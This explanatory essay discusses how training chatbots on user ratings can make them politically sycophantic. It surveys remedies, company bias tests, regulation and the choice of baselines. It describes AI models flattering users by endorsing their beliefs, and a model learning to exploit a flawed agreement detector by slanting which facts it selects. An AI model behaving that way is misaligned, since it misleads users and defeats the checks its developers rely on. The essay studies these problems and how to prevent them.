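Shapira and colleagues, whose theorems show how biased ratings can make a model more agreeable, also worked out a correction. It applies when the user has expressed a false belief. Developers subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses the belief, and leave the reward for corrections alone. The size of the penalty is

(1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

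where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. This amount keeps the rate of agreement exactly where it was before training.

Suppose again that the base model agrees half the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.4 more than every correcting one, and β is 1. A penalty of 0.4 keeps agreement at 50% instead of letting it rise to 60%. When scores vary, the penalty needed can differ from the average gap. In the earlier example, every agreeing answer scored 1, most corrections scored 0 and a few excellent ones scored 3. The average gap was 0.85, but at β = 1 a penalty of 0.33 is enough to keep agreement at 50%. A penalty of 0.85 would lower it to 37%.

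Many possible models would agree no more often than the base model does. Shapira and colleagues proved that exactly one of them is closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary training would have produced, and that this penalty produces it. The penalty lowers the odds of every agreeing answer by the same factor, so it changes only the balance between agreeing and correcting. Within each kind of answer, a clear one keeps its advantage over a muddled one.

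Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derived a single penalty that holds average agreement steady. Under that penalty, agreement could still rise on politics if it fell on arithmetic. The researchers did not test either version, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The penalty also only preserves the starting level of agreement, and the pretrained models that Yang and colleagues tested already sided with users on politics more than half the time.

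The penalty is also hardest to apply in politics. It needs a detector that recognizes agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a user's stance is often implicit and that selective framing can look like neutrality. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. It could stop telling users they are right but still select facts that support their views. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, that kind of slant made attitudes more extreme.

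### Changing whose feedback counts

In an experiment by Törnberg and colleagues, pooling feedback across political groups nearly eliminated the divergence between models. They also suggest balanced sampling, and checking before each release whether feedback from a different audience would have produced a different update.

Balancing ratings by party makes them less informative. If 80 of every 100 ratings come from Democrats and 20 from Republicans, and the company gives each party half the total weight, each Republican rating counts four times as much as a Democratic one. The 100 ratings then carry about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. The company also has to know or guess each rater's party, which many users might not want it to record.

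A company can pool feedback only from its own users, so the chatbots of two companies with opposite audiences could diverge even if each company pooled carefully. Törnberg and colleagues propose shared reference datasets, common evaluation standards, independent audits or a publicly run source of feedback. They expect voluntary cooperation to be difficult because companies want to protect their data, distinguish their products and please their existing users.

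Pooling may also move the political differences inside a single model, which would then answer users differently depending on their politics. In an exploratory test, Mistral adapted most to a user's stated party, although its copies had diverged least when they had different audiences. Qwen adapted least, and its copies had diverged most. The test was run only once per model, so the pattern may be due to chance.

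Stronger regularization would slow the divergence too. But companies normally regularize towards their own earlier models instead of a shared baseline, so it wouldn't bring their chatbots closer together. Stronger regularization would also preserve any political lean in the earlier model and slow useful learning, such as correcting errors that users have pointed out.

### Memory controls and neutral instructions

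Turning memory off removes one source of tailored answers, but users may have to repeat useful details, such as which district they vote in. A narrower control would let the chatbot remember the district but ignore remembered opinions when it answers political questions. The company would then have to decide which details reveal an opinion, and a user's job or church can reveal as much as their party. Neither control affects what the user types in the current conversation, which seems to influence answers much more than memory does.

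Developers can give a chatbot the same neutral instructions for every user. According to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic uses a system prompt to instruct Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms, and be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would accept. Since early 2024, the company has also used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit written character traits, such as discussing politics without taking sides, and this reward doesn't depend on users' approval. Anthropic says the system prompt isn't foolproof, and companies that build their own products on Claude don't have to follow the same standards.

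Instructing a chatbot to be neutral may not make it much less popular, since people generally preferred neutral answers in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. But neutrality can limit other remedies. One of Claude's traits includes the words "not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives", which would seem to rule out having the chatbot argue with users.

### Chatbots that argue back

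In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments with 1,035 Americans. Each person discussed the issue they felt most extreme about, out of Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy. One version of GPT-4o-mini contradicted them bluntly. Another also made counterarguments, but acknowledged their views and asked questions. A control group chatted about firefighters.

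Both versions made people's positions less extreme than the control conversation did, by just over a quarter of a standard deviation (SD). Only the version that listened made people warmer than the control did towards those who disagreed with them, by 0.23 SD on one measure and 0.31 SD on another. People were also far more willing to talk to the listening version again than to the blunt one, by 1.35 SD.

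Hruschka and Appel measured these effects immediately after the conversation, so they may have been brief. They also caution that making people's views more moderate isn't always good. If a minority is demanding equal rights, for example, a chatbot that moves its supporters towards the middle could do harm.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* did survey participants again later. Of the 1,983 people who talked to its partisan chatbots in September 2025, 1,627 answered the second survey at least four weeks later. The table compares three of the chatbots with one that supported the participant's own party and agreed with the participant. People rated their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100, and affective polarization here is the rating for their own party minus the rating for the other.

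| Chatbot | Change in affective polarization (points) | Change in satisfaction (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −0.80 |
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −0.28 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | −0.71 |

The last reduction disappeared when the researchers included only participants who had correctly recognized the chatbot's stance. None of the chatbots detectably moderated participants' own positions, and by the second survey none of the reductions in affective polarization was still statistically significant. The most effective chatbot presented itself as a supporter of the opposing party but agreed with the participant. It also reduced user satisfaction the least. To use that effect, a commercial chatbot would have to present itself as a supporter of one party.

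Arguing with a chatbot isn't always better than thinking alone. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, asked 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view, either with a chatbot or in an essay. People who defended their view against a chatbot moved further towards the other side than those who defended it in an essay. Among people asked to argue against their own view, those who used the chatbot moved no further than those who wrote an essay, and they understood the other side's perspective less afterwards. Only 58 people wrote essays, so these comparisons are imprecise.

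Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* cites a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which 77% wished that AI were better at providing alternative viewpoints and corrections. They may mean it and still give a thumbs-down to an answer that corrects them. A better tone probably reduces users' dissatisfaction with being challenged, but doesn't seem to remove it. In the partisan-expectations experiment, people were less satisfied when the chatbots disagreed with them, even though the chatbots were instructed to be civil. Hruschka and Appel didn't test whether listening removes the dissatisfaction entirely, because they compared the listening chatbot with a blunt one, not with one that agreed.

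Training on ratings could therefore remove the disagreement again. To keep it, a company would have to give those ratings less weight and accept that some users might leave for a more agreeable competitor.

### How companies test for political slant

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the company's main test, which has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without a valid reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, the worst of which scored 0.138. Strongly charged liberal questions produced the least neutral answers.

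Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines "bias" and is really trying to stop several specific behaviours. That makes the overall score hard to interpret, but some of those behaviours are relevant to the loop. For example, the score for amplifying the user's view directly measures one kind of sycophancy.

Anthropic tests its models for even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether both requests in a pair received equally helpful answers. It separately recorded refusals and whether the answers acknowledged the other side. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% for even-handedness and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic was also working with three outside organizations on a broader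 review of how its models handle free expression.

In its latest statement, *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI promises to monitor bias and refers to the 2025 test but gives no new scores.

### Would these tests catch a slow drift?

A company that ran the same test before every release would probably notice a sudden, large shift, but slow change is harder to see. Anthropic treats scores between 94% and 97% as similar and warns that results fluctuate between runs. A model that lost half a point with each version could go through six versions before the difference exceeded that range. Comparing each release with a fixed early version, using the same grader for both, would help. A newer grader that learned from the same users may share the drift it is supposed to detect.

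A chatbot can also score high for even-handedness and still mirror its users. If it argued every user's side with equal enthusiasm, it would treat paired requests identically. Auditors therefore need to measure both even-handedness and how often a chatbot acknowledges opposing views. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its answers.

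Neither company describes giving the model memories of a user during its main test, and Anthropic says its test covers only one answer to one short prompt. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 introduced a multi-turn test, but that test covers election integrity, which Anthropic assesses separately from political bias. *AI Pandering*, a paper by independent researchers, goes further and examines how quickly a chatbot starts agreeing with a user within a conversation and whether this carries over to the same user's chats about unrelated topics.

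OpenAI also applied its grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, which could include answers influenced by memory. It estimated that less than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of bias. Most answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher. If 5% of answers were political, less than 0.01% of all answers would be less than 0.2% of political ones.

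That check could easily miss the effect found in the Princeton audit. The average shift was too small to make most individual answers look biased, and a grader that sees only one answer can't compare it with the answer given without memory.

### Government rules

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Ars Technica, bars "woke" AI from federal contracts and requires "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking". In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts for language models. The order binds only agencies, but Feedbagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed* says the changes companies make in response will probably reach their public products.

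The case for such a rule is that taxpayers of all parties pay for these systems, and the government, as a large customer, can demand evidence of neutrality without regulating what every chatbot says. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests within four months of the order. But Anthropic had been reporting assessments of political bias since February 2025, so the order can't explain all of this work.

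The argument against the rule is that the government would be judging neutrality in disputes it is involved in. A company might soften accurate criticism of the president to protect a contract, then face the opposite pressure after the next election. The rule also might not cover the feedback loop, because a lean that a model picks up from its users' ratings might not count as a partisan judgement that its developers built in.

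The European Union's AI Act has no equivalent requirement for chatbots to be politically neutral. Tech and Social Cohesion describes the Act's main concerns as transparency, risk management and prohibited uses. The Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but general chatbots are not intended for that purpose. China's 2026 rules for "human-like" AI services target a different link in the loop by requiring companies to discourage addictive use and address emotional dependency. Less pressure to maximize use could weaken one incentive for companies to make chatbots agree with users, although the rules as described do not cover political balance.

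### Whose preferences set the baseline?

Törnberg and colleagues point out that pooling "does not remove politics from alignment", because someone must still choose whose preferences to pool. A company could use its own customers, all adults in a country, or people around the world, and each choice would produce a different target. If every person counts equally, majority views will win most comparisons. If Democrats and Republicans each get half the weight, people who support neither party get none. The researchers argue that the choice shouldn't be left by default to market share or to whoever gives the most feedback. They want public participation, independent oversight and a way to contest the result.

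Written principles avoid the need to poll anyone, but someone has to write them, and at present OpenAI and Anthropic mostly write their own. Publishing the principles lets outsiders criticize them but gives them no power to change them.

Neutrality also needs a standard, but Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Judges differ even with written criteria, and human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

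Andrew Hall proposes using the public's perceptions of slant instead. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, he says that measuring these perceptions and adjusting models accordingly could make the models more widely trusted. This would keep any one company or government from deciding alone what counts as slanted. But it could create another feedback loop. If chatbots shifted public opinion, the answers that people perceived as neutral would shift too, and companies would adjust their models to follow. If most people were wrong about a fact, they could also perceive an accurate answer as biased.

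Treating both sides identically doesn't depend on public opinion in this way, but it gives a weak claim the same weight as a strong one. Anthropic asks Claude to present multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Someone has to decide which questions lack consensus, and on subjects such as climate policy that decision is politically disputed too.

### One shared chatbot or several different ones?

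If no baseline can satisfy everyone, one option is to have several chatbots with openly different politics, like newspapers. Users would know what slant to expect, and no single company's idea of neutrality would reach the whole public. An error in one chatbot would also be less likely to appear in all the others, making lock-in around a single view harder. But people tend to pick their own side, as most liberals and conservatives did when He and colleagues offered them partisan fact-checkers. Labelling the chatbots would make this sorting easier and could start the spiral that Törnberg and colleagues describe.

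A shared chatbot gives people who disagree at least some of the same facts to argue about, and it gives auditors one system to check instead of many. But its mistakes reach everyone, and users have no obvious place to get a second opinion.

In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose an option between the two, a single product that shows several personas with different perspectives side by side. A user who asked about rent control might see a tenant organizer's answer next to a free-market economist's. Because everyone would see the same set of personas, people couldn't sort themselves simply by choosing a product, though they could still read only the answer they liked. Ghosh and colleagues base the proposal on a review of earlier research and call for studies with actual users.

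The personas would usually run on the same underlying model, so one company would still decide which perspectives to include and how well each was presented. A weak conservative persona next to a strong liberal one could be more misleading than a single slanted answer, because the user would appear to have heard both sides.
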